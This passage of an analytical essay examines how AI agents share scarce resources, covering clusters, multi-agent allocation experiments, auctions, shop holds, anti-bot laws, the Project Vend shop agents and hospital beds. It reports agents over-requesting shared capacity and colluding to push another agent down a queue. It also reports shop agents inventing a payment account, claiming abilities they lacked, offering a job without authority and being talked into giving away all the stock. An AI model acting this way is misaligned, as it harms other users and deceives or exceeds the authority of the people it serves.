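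The login nodes, where users connect and prepare their work, are different because users share them without going through the queue. The USC software blocks heavy computation there and directs the agent to submit it to the scheduler instead. This is in effect a rivalry rule, because the same computation is acceptable once the scheduler has assigned a machine to it.

### What the agent cannot see

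To calculate displacement itself, an agent would need to know how many GPUs are free, which waiting jobs could use them, and how long its own job will last. Many clusters make part of this information public. For example, UCR HPCC's *Queue Policies* explains how users at the University of California, Riverside, can list every job by priority.

An idle GPU may still be needed. A large training job needs all its GPUs at once, so some may stand idle while the scheduler gathers the rest. Two Meta clusters averaged 83% and 85% utilisation, yet Kokolis and colleagues call them fully loaded. An agent that assumed nobody needed the idle GPUs would often be wrong.

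Agents are also poor at predicting how long their own jobs will take. In the eight-GPU task, Claude models underestimated the length of the longest job relative to the others in every plan they wrote for the harness, by a factor of 1.4 to 12. An agent might take GPUs for an hour when it expects little demand and still hold them when the next group arrives.

Even checking the queue uses a shared resource, the scheduler. Aalto University's *AI Agents on HPC* tells agents to wait at least 15 seconds between checks. The draft *AI agent guide* for LUMI, a European supercomputer, bans tools that check every few seconds because they have slowed the scheduler for everyone and sometimes made it unresponsive.

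It is better for the scheduler to do the calculation, because it can see the whole queue. Many schedulers already use backfill, which starts a small job early only if it will finish before a job ahead of it needs the machines. This ensures that the small job displaces no other job. Google's engineers can also run a proposed change through a simulator of Borg to see whether it would evict important jobs.

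A scheduler records only the jobs that people submit. It has no record of researchers who see a long queue and decide not to submit, so the measured displacement is too low. Reserved quota, by contrast, can overstate demand. Verma and colleagues found that many Google teams bought more quota than they needed, as insurance against future shortages.

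## Experiments with several agents drawing on one capacity

Agents often have to share capacity without a cluster scheduler, which has information about every job before it assigns a machine. Each agent chooses knowing little about what the others are about to do. Three experiments from 2026 tested groups of agents in this position. The agents sometimes asked for too much, sometimes left capacity idle, and sometimes did both at once.

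### Five agents and one server

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, had five agents share a server that could supply 20 units of computing power per round. The agents produced images, text, video, code and speech. In each of five rounds, every agent requested between 2 and 8 units, so an equal share was 4. If the requests came to 20 or less, each agent got what it asked for. Above 20, the server cut every request by the same factor:

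units received = units requested × (20 / total requested)²

Because the ratio of capacity to total requests is squared, overload reduces the amount the server delivers. If all five agents ask for 8 units, the total is 40 and each receives 8 × (1/2)² = 2 units. The server delivers only 10 of its 20 units, and each agent gets half of what it would have received if all five had asked for 4.

Even so, an agent that wants only computing power for itself does best by asking for 8, whatever the others do.

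| Each of the other four asks for | Agent asks for 4 and gets | Agent asks for 8 and gets |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 8 |
| 4 | 4 | 5.6 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 2 |

In the middle row, the agent gains 1.6 units by asking for 8, and the other four agents lose 4.9 in total. The displacement formula gives a loss of 4, because the others want 16 of the 20 units and the slack is 4. The formula understates the loss because it assumes an overloaded server still delivers its full capacity.

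Huang and colleagues tried three prompts. The first ranked the agent's own quality above avoiding the cut, the second reversed that order, and the third stated both goals without ranking them. The second and third prompts reduced the overload, but none of the three eliminated it, even though the agents received a report on allocations and cuts after every round. Some agents kept their requests high and left the others to cut back. An agent that tries to keep the total within 20 still has to guess what the other four will request.

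The test was small, with three repetitions for each prompt, and Huang and colleagues don't name the model. The squared cut is also harsher than a server that makes excess requests wait. But the incentive to ask for too much follows from the arithmetic and doesn't depend on the model.

Overload can also do lasting damage. In a groundwater game from *Dual Exam* (2026), a set of tests for AI agents, twelve participants requested 129 units from a stock of 100 in the first round. In a forest game, they requested 157 units from a stock of the same size. Both stocks fell to zero, and they extracted nothing in the remaining five rounds. A server's 20 units, by contrast, are available again in the next round.

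### Scarcity, diversity and learning

*Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* (Johnson, 2026) studies seven agents that repeatedly decide whether to try to use a resource with room for C of them, as when seven electric cars share two charging points. The agents don't know C, and they use language models small enough to run on a device without an internet connection.

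In each round, an agent's model reads how many agents tried in recent rounds and gives a probability for each possible next number. Code outside the agent adds up the probabilities from 0 to C, which gives q, the forecast chance that everyone who tries will fit. The agent's disposition, p, then determines how it uses the forecast:

chance of trying = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

At p = 1 the agent follows the forecast, and at p = 0 it does the opposite. If at most C agents try, those that tried gain a point and the rest lose one. If more than C try, the scores reverse.

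Johnson compared increasingly sophisticated populations of agents. In the simplest, every agent tries with probability C/7. The others add learning (agents adjust that probability as they play), a mix of different models, and a tendency to form groups with agents of similar disposition.

The additions helped when the resource was plentiful but made overload more frequent when it was scarce. When there was room for fewer than about half the agents, the simplest population overloaded least often, and identical models that learned overloaded most often. With one place for seven agents, the most elaborate population overloaded in 91.5% of rounds, while agents that each try with probability 1/7 would be expected to overload in about 26%. When there was room for more than about 60% of the agents, a mix of models that learned brought overload close to zero. With five places for seven agents, the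 simplest population would overload in about 36% of rounds. Johnson found the crossover near one half with 7, 11 and 15 agents.

Learning raises overload because agents that learn from the same history start to act together. The most elaborate population usually split into two opposed groups of three and a single agent. With one place and a forecast that it will be full, the agents that follow the forecast stay away, but the opposed group tries for the place and overloads it. With five places, the group that follows the forecast fits easily. When places are scarce, forming groups can even reduce overload by breaking up a larger crowd. With 15 agents, grouping lowered overload by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for 40% of them and raised it by 8.9 points when there was room for 67%.

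Johnson recommends giving seven cars identical, simple software if they share two chargers, and diverse models that learn if they share five. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because the simplest agents had an advantage. To make them try to use the capacity, C, with probability C/7, a designer has to know both the capacity and the number of agents. That is close to assigning each agent a share, so the result supports setting shares in advance at least as much as it supports simple software.

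Johnson also measured only overload, which would be zero if no agent tried to use the capacity. In the most elaborate population, only three or four agents tried on average even when there was room for more, so some capacity went unused. The models were small, with at most 410 million parameters, and the comparison varied their diversity, learning and grouping more than their ability. Johnson cites work by Mori and colleagues in which larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse in the same game, but those models are now more than a year old.

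### Nine agents and two servers

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) used current models in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. Sixteen agents each had one job to finish within four rounds, and in each round they could choose server A, choose server B or wait. They could not message one another or see one another's current choices. Server B could finish two jobs in every round. Server A was down at first, then recovered and could take six jobs a round, but the shared status report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as unavailable.

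The delay made the agents too cautious. In one test, twelve agents still had jobs to do, and none had tried A since it recovered. With either the basic instructions or a reminder of the rules, Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna never chose A in 1,152 decisions, so six places went unused while the agents competed for two. A 69-word explanation that A might recover and then stay up raised the share choosing A to 99% for Haiku and 58% for Luna, but only with a more detailed status report. With the short report, the share stayed below 2%.

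In another test, nine agents each had one decision left, and all of them saw a correct record showing that A had just served a request. A could finish six jobs and B two, so the best possible total was eight. Haiku sent all nine requests to A. Six jobs finished, three failed, and B did nothing.

This was not in each agent's own interest. If the other eight choose A, an agent has a six-in-nine chance of success at A and is certain to succeed at B. But the nine agents ran on the same model with the same prompt, so they chose with the same probabilities. If one of them had reasoned that it should choose B, the others would probably have done so too, and B can finish only two jobs.

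| How nine agents choose | Jobs finished |
|---|---|
| All choose B | 2 |
| All choose A | 6 |
| Each chooses A with probability 0.74 | 7.40 on average |
| Someone sends seven to A and two to B | 8 |

Agents that choose independently with the same probability can average at most 7.40 jobs. None of five models reached that average over 24 groups each. Haiku, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 6.00 jobs and Luna 6.04. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite averaged 4.88 because it sent most requests to the smaller server. More reasoning did not solve the problem, since Sol and Opus both reasoned at a medium setting and still fell short. Telling Haiku and Luna how many agents were competing made no difference on average.

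Ezaki and colleagues gave the agents different inputs by adding a random number to each prompt without saying what it was for. This helped two of the models.

| Numbers in the prompts | Sol, jobs finished | Gemini, jobs finished |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.00 | 5.04 |
| The same number for all nine agents | 5.12 | 5.50 |
| A different number for each agent | 7.25 | 7.25 |

Sol sent almost as many requests to A when the agents in a group had different numbers (158 of 216) as when they shared one (160 of 216), so the improvement came from spreading the requests within each group. Haiku kept choosing A until a rule specified which numbers meant A and which meant B. It then averaged 7.46, slightly above 7.40 because of the particular numbers drawn. A rule that directed only the low numbers to B made Luna worse, because many of the agents with higher numbers, which were free to choose, also chose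 B.

Crowding matters only when time and capacity are short. When Ezaki and colleagues left six jobs instead of nine, or allowed a second round, Haiku and Luna lost nothing by sending everything to A. The experiments cover only two servers and one recovery, and the same prompts gave somewhat different results on different dates. But similar failures occur elsewhere. In one case in *Dual Exam*, four hospitals with room for three each were allocated 0, 6, 3 and 3, although the total equals their combined capacity.

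### Why each request can pass when the total does not

As with the token requests at Uber, a reversibility rule or a risk tier would have allowed almost every request in the two server experiments. The rivalry rule leads to a different decision only if the agent can tell what the other agents want, which is difficult when they make requests at the same moment.

Suppose each of the five agents counts only requests that the server has already recorded. Like the two agents that overspent a shared budget, all five see the full amount as available. Each makes a permissible request for 8, and the requests total 40.

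Suppose each agent counts everything the others might ask for. The other four could ask for 32 units in total, so the slack is zero and any request could displace another agent. All five agents go to the allocator, and the 20 units go unused until it answers. An agent that relied on the late status report would be equally cautious, because it would think A's capacity was zero when it was six.

More careful reasoning about displacement by each agent does not solve this, since agents that apply the same rule to the same facts reach the same answer. For simultaneous requests, the rivalry rule therefore has to rely on holds or shares, which treat the agents differently or limit them in advance. The system could process requests one at a time and place a hold for each, as with a shared budget. The first two agents would then get 8 units each, the third would get 4, and the last two would have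 to go to the allocator. Alternatively, the allocator could give each agent a share of 4, so that all five could act at the same moment without exceeding 20.

### Dividing 20 units

Suppose five agents want to use a 20-unit server today, and each job is useless without its full amount.

| Job | Units needed | Value if it runs today |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 2 | $100 |
| Image | 4 | $120 |
| Code | 6 | $300 |
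| Voice | 8 | $160 |
| Video | 8 | $240 |

The jobs need 28 units, so at least one has to wait. The outcome depends on how the company divides the server.

| Method | Jobs that run | Units put to use | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared cut from the first experiment | None, since each gets 51% of its need | 0 | $0 |
| Equal shares of 4 | Text, Image | 6 | $220 |
| Queue, in the order Video, Voice, Image, Code, Text | Video, Voice, Image | 20 | $520 |
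| Lottery for the order, skipping jobs that don't fit | Varies | 18 or 20 | $671 on average |
| Auction in which each job bids its value | Text, Image, Code, Video | 20 | $760 |
| Central allocator that knows every need and value | Text, Image, Code, Video | 20 | $760 |

A company can set equal shares without information about the jobs, and every agent can act at once, but here 14 units sit idle. The company could reduce the waste by letting agents save their shares, so that the video agent could skip a day and use 8 units the next. *Quota Marketplace* (2026), a study of how to divide chips for machine learning, describes systems that give each user hours of chip access and some choice about when to use them.

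A queue uses the whole server, but it favors whoever asks first and can go wrong if claimants can change its order. In another test by Huang and colleagues, agents A, B and C each needed a GPU for six hours and then for another four, but only 20 hours were affordable. After finishing a stage, an agent could move one of the others to the front of the queue. In four of six trials, A moved C ahead of B, and it never helped B. When the move was free, A and C tended to help each other finish both stages, and B could not complete its job.

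The alliance was efficient. In the original order, all three agents would have finished the first stage and none would have had enough GPU time left for the second, whereas A and C completed two jobs in exactly 20 hours. Any allocator who wanted finished jobs would also have had to leave an agent out. The alliance is objectionable under the rivalry rule because A and C decided B's claim while wanting the GPU themselves.

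In a lottery, no agent gains by asking early or exaggerating a job's value. But the lottery in this example favors small jobs, since Text runs in 88% of draws and Video in 62%. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) reports that language-model agents reached better results under set procedures, including choosing in a random order, than when they negotiated freely. A lottery run by the system works better than a separate random choice by each agent. In the two-server case, the system could shuffle the nine jobs and always send seven to A and two to B.

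A central allocator gets the best result only if its information is accurate. If the voice agent falsely reports a value of $400, the allocator runs Voice instead of Video, and the real value falls to $680. Ezaki and colleagues suggest a coordinating AI that assigns jobs one by one and updates the remaining capacity after each. They also propose comparing this AI with a simple scheduler that has the same information, but they have not yet run that test.

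### Auctions among agents

An auction discourages exaggeration by making the winner pay. *Quota Marketplace* defines the market-clearing price as the highest price at which buyers still take every unit. In the example, this price is $30 a unit. Text and Code are worth $50 a unit, Image and Video are worth $30, and together the four need 20 units. Voice is worth $20 a unit, so its agent drops out. It could still win by bidding $400, but it would then pay more than the job is worth. A team with a large budget might do that anyway. The result would then reflect the team's wealth more than the value of its work.

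In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose removing that advantage by giving each user the same amount of a virtual currency, which their agents would use to bid for computing power, data or priority. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who imagined dividing resources by an auction in which everyone has equal money. The result should pass the envy test, meaning that nobody would prefer another person's purchases and leftover money to their own.

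Suppose each agent in the five-job example gets 120 credits. At any price above 15 credits a unit, neither Video nor Voice can afford the 8 units it needs, so at least 8 units go unsold. At 15 credits, all five agents can afford their full needs, which total 28 units, and Video and Voice both bid all their credits for the last 8 units. The bids don't show that Video is worth $80 more, so the auctioneer might have to toss a coin. If Voice loses, its user would prefer Video's 8 units to 120 unspent credits, so the result fails the envy test unless credits keep their value for another day. Equal money therefore works better over many auctions, where an agent can save credits on quiet days for important ones.

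Tomašev and colleagues raise their own objections. More capable agents may bid better or get more out of the same resources, so equal credits don't ensure an equal contest. People who have no agent, or don't want one to bid for them, need another way to have their wishes counted. Fairness can also reduce total value, a loss that economists call the price of fairness. With strictly equal shares in the example, this loss is $760 − $220 = $540.

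A further objection, which the economics blog Knowledge Problem raises, is that people discover some of what they want only when they see a result and realise it isn't what they meant. A bid based on incomplete instructions can direct the server to the wrong job even if the auction works perfectly.

Experiments with bidding agents give mixed results. In *BLAST* (2026), a simulation of trading in radio spectrum, language-model agents made 84 trades in one type of auction, while agents that followed fixed formulas made 25. Efficiency gains were mixed, and outcomes were slightly more unequal. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) examines work that passes through a chain of paid steps. With only one seller at each step, the market could collapse because too little of the final payment reached the earlier sellers. Several competing sellers at each step prevented this.

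Strange Loop Canon's *The Tragedy of the Agentic Commons* makes the best case for prices, using a simulation in which customers' agents send requests to service providers. When every customer had an agent, providers received five times as many requests, the share they answered fell from 48% to 2%, and net welfare dropped by 88%. Adding prices recovered most of the loss. But the simulation compared prices with no allocation method, so it does not show that an auction would work better than a quota or a lottery.

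An agent that bids for capacity, like one that joins a cluster's queue, submits its claim to an allocator. But someone still has to decide who may bid, how many credits each person gets and whether unused credits expire.

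## Shop stock and holds that can be cancelled

When a customer puts an item in an online cart, many shops hold it for a few minutes while the customer pays. The hold is reversible, since the customer can empty the cart, and low-risk, since no money changes hands and nothing is damaged. But nobody else can buy the item until the hold ends.

Suppose a shop has ten lamps, and other customers want three of them.

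| Agent's action | Reversibility rule | Risk tier | Rivalry rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds one lamp | Runs | Runs | Runs |
| Holds all ten lamps | Runs | Runs | Goes to the shop |
| Buys one cheap lamp that the shop won't take back | Asks | Runs | Runs |

The two common rules treat a hold on ten lamps like a hold on one, although the larger hold leaves three customers without a lamp. The reversibility rule also delays the purchase in the last row, even though that purchase deprives nobody.

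A customer's agent usually can't tell how many other people want a lamp. The shop can still apply the rivalry rule by limiting how many lamps each customer may hold and for how long. An agent that stays within those limits is using a share of the stock.

### Denial of inventory

Security specialists already treat some holds as attacks. OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, includes *OAT-021 Denial of Inventory* in its list of automated threats to websites. The entry describes programs that keep other customers from buying items in limited stock by holding the items and never buying them. A scalper, by contrast, acquires the goods. The definition also covers hotel rooms, restaurant tables and flight seats, as well as queue positions and parts of a budget outside commerce.

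Impart Security (2026), a vendor's blog, gives the example of a product that sells out in under a minute. Two days later the stock is still in carts, and real customers see it as unavailable. Holding stock in carts this way is also called "seat spinning", a name that comes from airline seats.

One way to measure a hold is in item-hours, the number of items multiplied by the hours they are off sale. Ten items held for 15 minutes are 2.5 item-hours, and ten items held for two days are 480. A program could keep ten items off sale for two days with 192 consecutive rounds of 15-minute holds, and a check that looks at each action separately would approve every round.

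Item-hours measure how much stock a hold removes from sale, not how many buyers it displaces. One lamp held for two and a half hours is also 2.5 item-hours, but it leaves nine on sale and displaces nobody unless at least ten customers come in that time. A hold on all ten lamps displaces the first customer who arrives.

A shop can cap item-hours by combining a maximum number of items, an expiry time and a limit on renewals. If each account may hold two lamps for 15 minutes once a day, it can take at most half an item-hour off sale. To block all ten lamps around the clock, a hoarder would need five accounts for each of the day's 96 quarter-hours, or 480 accounts.

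The best expiry time depends on the buyer and the good. A person may need several minutes to find a bank card, while an agent can pay in seconds, so a shop could reasonably give agents shorter holds. If a hold on a lamp expires after 15 minutes, the shop can still sell the lamp that evening, but a restaurant can't fill a table for dinner if the hold expires after dinner is over.

Agents can cause the same shortage without bad intent. Suppose the ten lamps come in several colours, and each of four agents tries to hold three so that its user can choose one. The first three agents hold nine lamps, and the fourth holds the last one. A fifth customer finds none available, although the four users will buy only four lamps in total.

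### Laws on tickets and restaurant tables

Lawmakers have mostly dealt with software that takes scarce goods by protecting the seller's own rules. According to the text quoted by the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, the US Better Online Ticket Sales (BOTS) Act of 2016 bans bypassing a technical control that a ticket seller uses to enforce posted ticket limits or purchasing rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the act, says it covers public events at venues that hold more than 200 people.

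Under the rivalry rule, the seller is the allocator and a posted limit of, say, four tickets is each buyer's share. The quoted wording doesn't mention a completed purchase, so a program that broke the limit only to hold seats might also violate the Act. The Act doesn't depend on automation, so a person who opens many accounts or disguises an internet address may break it too, according to National Law Review.

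Enforcement started slowly. Robertson reports in *FTC fines three ticket scalping companies for illegally using bots* that the FTC brought its first three cases in 2021, against brokers who had bought more than 150,000 tickets and agreed to pay $3.7 million in total. That is less than $25 a ticket, which a reseller could easily earn back on a popular concert.

Enforcement picked up after an executive order in March 2025. The FTC investigated Ticketmaster itself over its efforts to stop resale bots, with possible penalties of $53,000 per violation, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Scrutinizes Ticketmaster Efforts to Stop Resale Bots*. The FTC later filed a case against Ticketmaster, which denied breaking the law. In April 2026 a federal judge in Maryland refused to dismiss another FTC case, against a reseller that had used thousands of Ticketmaster accounts. The reseller had argued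 that the Act didn't apply because it used no bots, as Koenig (2026) reports in *FTC's BOTS Suit Survives Because Law Not Just About Bots*.

These cases concern brokers, resellers and a ticket seller, and the outcome in none of them depended on an AI agent. A ruling on a different statute suggests how courts might treat one. According to Masnick and Moody, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in August 2026 that under the federal hacking law a person, not the agent, does the "accessing". It is harder to settle which person that is. If courts read the BOTS Act the same way, someone who told an agent to get 20 tickets could be liable for the 20 accounts it opened, but the agent's developer might be liable too.

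New York applied a similar idea to restaurants. Brokers had used bots to book tables and resold them for as much as $1,000, not including the meal, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Black Market for Hot Restaurant Bookings Shut Down by Law* (2024). The Restaurant Reservation Anti-Piracy Act, which took effect on 17 February 2025, bans websites and apps from listing or selling a restaurant's tables without a written agreement with the restaurant. It doesn't ban all resale (Weiss, 2025, *New York Curbs Scalping of Restaurant Reservations*). The restaurant therefore decides who may hand out its tables, even though anyone can cancel a booking.

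The New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A843* (2025) sets penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, which booking services can incur for each restaurant on each day. A service that listed 50 restaurants for 30 days could owe $1.5 million.

The law's sponsors say it works. In *Policy that performs is a win for New Yorkers*, Fernandez and Bores (2025) cite data from the booking platform Resy showing that no-shows caused by bots and brokers have fallen 90% since the second quarter of 2024. The largest quarterly drop, 68%, came between the first and second quarters of 2025, just as the law took effect. But if the 90% fall is measured to the second quarter of 2025, no-shows had already fallen by about 69% by the first quarter. Brokers may have left early because they knew the law was coming, or platforms may have improved their own defences. Fernandez and Bores mention no fines, so the data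 can't show whether enforcement or the law's mere existence made the difference.

### Agents that run shops

The seller can have an agent too. In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI safety, had a Claude Sonnet 3.7 agent nicknamed Claudius run a small refrigerator shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose what to stock, when to reorder and what to charge, and dealt with customers over the office chat. It ordered stock by email from Andon Labs, which acted as the wholesaler. Under the instructions that Willison quotes in *Project Vend*, Claudius had to make a profit, would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero, and was advised not to place orders much larger than the 30 or so of each product that the shop could store.

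Claudius lost money. Its errors were of very different kinds, and only some of them concerned rivalrous goods.

| Error | Rivalrous good involved |
|---|---|
| Sold tungsten cubes for less than they cost | The shop's cash |
| Gave away items, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube | Cash, and stock if another customer wanted the item |
| Raised a price because of high demand only once, from $2.50 to $2.95 | Stock, which went to whoever came first |
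| Passed up $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online | None |
| Told customers to pay into an account that it had made up | None |
| Claimed that it would deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer | None |

Even in the first three rows, the rivalry rule would have helped less than one might expect. Giving away a bag of chips deprives no other customer while 29 bags remain. The cash belonged to one shop with one agent, so a badly priced cube mainly left the shop with less to spend on its next order. A weekly cap on discounts and gifts, like any share, would have limited the loss without preventing it.

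Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, more locations and better tools. Claudius could now see what it had paid for each item and could collect a customer's money before ordering. It still had no way to pay suppliers itself, so a person checked every purchase. The business improved, and loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Anthropic credits much of this to procedures, such as making Claudius research prices and delivery times before quoting them.

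Anthropic also added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, with the power to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and gifts by half. But Cash approved lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused it. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits. Both agents ran on the same underlying model, which Anthropic thinks is why they shared blind spots. An allocator like this formally satisfies the rivalry rule but adds little protection.

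Two other failures in the second phase did not involve scarcity. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures. Claudius, which had no authority to hire, also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. When Anthropic let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test the system, the reporters talked it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). The giveaway is the clearest rivalry error in the project, because any later customer would have found the shop empty.

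In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a full shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, where a Claude-based agent called Luna has a corporate credit card and handles hiring, stock, prices and suppliers (Axios, *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026). Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs runs such businesses without human decision-makers, using a lead agent with helpers for tasks such as procurement. However, an SFGate reporter quoted on Slashdot wrote that people still had to rubber-stamp Luna's decisions.

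By September, Luna's starting fund of $100,000 had shrunk to $60,000, and revenue was far below the cost of tokens. The stock included board games, paperbacks and, according to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), many candles. During one reporter's visit, two customers came in over about an hour and neither bought anything. With so few buyers, no sale prevents another customer from buying. The scarce goods are the shop's cash and shelf space, and the candles use up both. A Stockholm café run by an agent called Mona has a similar problem. It makes fewer than ten sales on most days, and its tokens often cost at least as much as the day's revenue, according to Tuutti's *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (2026).

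### When selling needs coordination

A busier shop might use several selling agents, and two of them could sell the same last item. They could avoid this by consulting each other before every sale, but that is slow. *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)* (Bailis, Fekete and colleagues, 2014) shows exactly when programs that share a database can skip the consultation.

Bailis and colleagues' test starts from a rule that the records must always satisfy, such as "stock is never below zero". Several computers keep copies of the records, change them separately and combine the changes later. The operations pass the test if any two valid copies with a common starting point combine into a valid result. Bailis and colleagues prove that a system can always answer requests and keep every copy valid without coordination if and only if its operations pass.

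Suppose the stock is s, and two agents change it by a and b without talking. Each checks only its own copy:

s + a ≥ 0 and s + b ≥ 0

The combined stock is s + a + b. If both agents add stock, a and b are positive and the total can't fall below zero, so the agents never need to consult each other. If s = 1 and each agent sells one lamp, both copies show a valid stock of 0, but the combined stock is −1, so the shop has promised a lamp it doesn't have.

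In this test, placing a hold is like a sale because it lowers the stock on offer, and cancelling a hold is like a delivery because it raises the stock. An agent can therefore safely cancel a hold without consulting anyone, but it should consult before placing one.

Whether agents need to coordinate depends on the rule as well as the operation. Suppose a shelf has room for 30 cans and holds 15, and two agents each order ten more. Each expects the shelf to hold 25, but the total is 35. With an upper limit, agents have to coordinate when they add stock but not when they sell it. Similarly, they have to coordinate if customers want a particular seat, but if any free seat will do, each agent can assign seats on its own from a separate block.

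Avoiding coordination saves a lot of time. In one of the experiments, eight servers completed over 12 million simple operations a second without coordination, but about 1.1 million when they had to lock each record first.

The coordination test resembles the rivalry rule but gives different answers when stock is plentiful and when one customer holds all of it. Selling one lamp out of a thousand fails the test because enough simultaneous sales could exhaust the stock, although in practice the sale may displace nobody. A hoarder who holds all ten lamps leaves the available stock at zero, which satisfies the rule "stock is never below zero". Bailis and colleagues acknowledge that the test protects only the rules that somebody has written down. The stock rule does not cover what other customers want.

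Shares reduce the need for coordination but don't remove it. Bailis and colleagues give the example of a $100 bank balance divided among five servers, each of which can pay out $20 without checking with the others. A shop can do the same by dividing ten lamps among agents A, B and C.

| Event | A | B | C | Unsold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The shop divides the stock | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| A sells two and B sells three | 2 | 0 | 3 | 5 |
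| A customer asks B for one, so C transfers one to B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| B sells it | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| A customer asks A for three, so C transfers one to A | 3 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| A sells three | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C sells the last lamp | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agents sell ten lamps and consult each other only twice. Each agent has authority to sell only until its own share runs out, however many lamps the shop has left. B therefore has to ask while half the stock is unsold, while C can sell the last lamp without asking anyone.

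As with a divided budget, an agent that can't reach the others may run out of stock, and B would then turn its customer away even though five lamps were unsold. The shop could make this less likely by giving more lamps to the agents that usually sell more. Transfers are easy here because all three agents work for the same shop. If each earned a commission, C would have a reason to refuse a transfer, and the shop would have to decide on transfers itself.

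### Buying the last item

People routinely buy the last lamp in a shop without asking whether anyone else wants it. A customer who arrives a minute later has lost nothing that was theirs, and the sale gives the shop a reason to order more. It seems strange to expect an agent to show more restraint than its user would, so one might conclude that the agent owes other buyers nothing.

This is right for an ordinary purchase, and the rivalry rule permits it. The shop is the allocator, and by putting the lamp on sale it has already decided that whoever pays first may have it. An agent that pays the price follows that decision, much as an agent does when it joins a cluster's queue.

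A buyer's agent may even have a duty to take the last lamp rather than leave it for a stranger. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that in June 2026 Senator Mark Warner proposed a federal registry of trusted AI agents that would have to act like fiduciaries, putting their users' interests first.

Competition is a much weaker defence of hoarding than of buying. Paying for the lamp is some evidence that the buyer wants it, but a hoarder gives up nothing and also loses the shop a sale. Loyalty to the user doesn't prevent hoarding. An agent that holds seats on three flights while its user decides is serving the user well, and a fiduciary duty gives it no reason to release two of them early, so the airline has to set the limit.

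Evading a seller's limit is harder to judge because the evader does pay. Key Investment Group, which owns several ticket resellers, sued over the FTC's reading of the BOTS Act in 2025, arguing that under this reading the Act would cover standard practice in the resale market (Moderelli, 2025, *FTC Targets Secondary Ticketing Industry for BOTS Act Violations*). Resellers can also argue that they move tickets to the fans who will pay most, but a seller who wanted that result could hold an auction and keep the money. A seller who limits each buyer to four tickets has chosen to spread them more widely, and a buyer with 50 accounts overrides that choice. Limits matter more as agents multiply because a ticket queue stops working once people can send a million agents to wait in it, as Unpredictable Patterns' *The token race* points out.

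Sellers may have selfish reasons for their rules, though. Tunguz (2026), in *No Shirt, No Shoes, No Service for Bots*, says that United Airlines and Amazon block shopping agents at checkout because agents ignore the advertisements and extras that bring in 12% to 20% of revenue. The rivalry rule supports a seller's limits only where stock is scarce. A shop with thousands of unsold lamps may be entitled to turn every agent away, but it can't justify this as saving stock for other customers.

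What an agent may do therefore depends on whom it acts for as well as on how much stock remains.

| Agent | Acts for | May do alone | Needs the shop's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop's own agent | The shop | Sell from its share of the stock and spend within its budget | To exceed either |
| Buyer's agent | A customer who may buy | Buy within the posted limits and hold items until the hold expires | To take more or hold longer |
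| Hoarder | Someone who wants the stock off sale | The same, until the shop can identify it | To hold anything, once identified |

A hoarder's first hold looks just like a buyer's, so the shop has to judge by what the account does next. It can track how many held items each account buys, how often the account renews its holds, and whether several accounts act together. This doesn't prove intent, because honest customers often abandon carts, but the shop can protect its other customers without proof. The more items an account holds without buying, and the longer it holds them, the shorter the shop can make its holds. The shop can restore their length when the account buys something.

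## Hospital beds

When a hospital holds a bed for one patient, another sick patient can be left without one. That patient often waits in the emergency department after a doctor has decided to admit them, which hospitals call boarding.

### The actions in bed management

Software can help to manage beds at several points, and only some of them deprive anyone of a bed.

| Action | Does it displace anyone? | Can staff undo it? | Who bears the cost |
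|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting a discharge | No | Yes, by correcting the forecast | Nobody, unless staff have already acted on it |
| Ranking waiting patients | Only if beds then go out in that order and there are too few | Yes, until the next bed goes | Patients whom the old order kept waiting |
| Holding a bed | Yes, if another patient could use it now | Yes, at once | The patient who waited during the hold |
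| Assigning a bed | Yes, if another patient could use it now | Yes, until the patient moves | The patient passed over, and nurses who prepared for the wrong one |
| Transferring a patient | Yes, if another patient needs the new bed | Only by a second transfer | The patient, nurses, cleaners and anyone waiting for either bed |

Ranking patients is a borderline case. A priority list does not by itself deprive anyone of a bed, and a bed manager can ignore it. But if the next free bed automatically goes to the patient at the top, the agent that ranks the patients also decides who waits.

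Undoing a patient transfer can take more actions than making it. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) models bed management as a set of formal actions and counts each one equally. Moving a patient from bed 1 to bed 2 leaves bed 1 dirty. To reverse the move, staff have to clean bed 1, move the patient back and then clean bed 2, so undoing one action takes three. If another patient has taken bed 1, staff also need a third bed.

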